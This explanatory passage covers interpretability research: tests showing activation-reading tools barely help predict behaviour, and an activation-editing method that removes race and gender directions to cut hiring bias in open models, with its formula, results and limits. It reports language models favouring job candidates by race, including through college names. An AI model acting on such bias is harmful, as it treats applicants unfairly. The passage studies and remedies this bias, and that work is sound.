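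Several tools are designed to translate activations into words. Sparse autoencoders, for example, break activations down into a small number of recurring patterns, which researchers then label. Karvonen and colleagues tested three such tools by giving an AI agent a conversation and a proposed edit, and asking whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. The agent predicted no better with any of the tools than from the conversation alone. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. One tool describes activations in full sentences, and its output included an explicit statement of cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

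That test covered only tools that read activations, because a tool that altered them would come close to running the experiment itself. Karvonen and Marks did alter them in 2025, to remove bias from hiring decisions. At each layer, their method goes through these steps:

1. Run the model on invented scenarios that signal either a Black or a White person, and average the activations for each group.
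2. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to get a direction that tracks race.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. While the model reads a real résumé, move every set of activations to the midpoint along that direction and leave everything else as it was.

They do the same for gender. For one direction, the last step is

v′ = v − (v·u − b) × u

Here v is the list of activations, u is the direction (with length 1), v·u is how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. If those averages are 1 and 3, b is 2. Activations at 2.8 then move back by 0.8 to 2, and the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart.

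The team tested this on four open models. With simple prompts, instructions not to discriminate kept the racial gap in interview rates below 2 percentage points. Adding details about Meta raised the gap to as much as 11 points. Editing the activations reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most settings and under 2.5 in all, but it also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

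The edit also worked when a résumé hinted at race only through a college. The models favoured candidates with links to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those with links to Georgetown or Emory. The researchers had derived the direction used in the edit from other material, yet the edit greatly reduced this gap. These colleges differ in more than race, but the result suggests the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' reputations.

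An auditor can detect bias without any of this by testing pairs of résumés with different names. The edit gives the auditor evidence about the cause of the bias, and gives the employer a remedy that depends less on the wording of its instructions. But it requires access to the network's internals, which companies that sell models usually keep private. Karvonen and Marks measured bias in the commercial models but edited only open ones. They also compared only Black with White candidates and men with women, so the edit wouldn't necessarily remove other biases, such as one against older applicants.

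An average gap across many résumés is much less useful to an applicant, because it doesn't show whether race affected one particular refusal. An auditor with access could check by running that person's résumé with and without the edit and comparing the answers, repeating the test if the model's answers vary. Applicants could do a rougher version of this test by changing the name on their résumés, if the employer let them submit altered ones.
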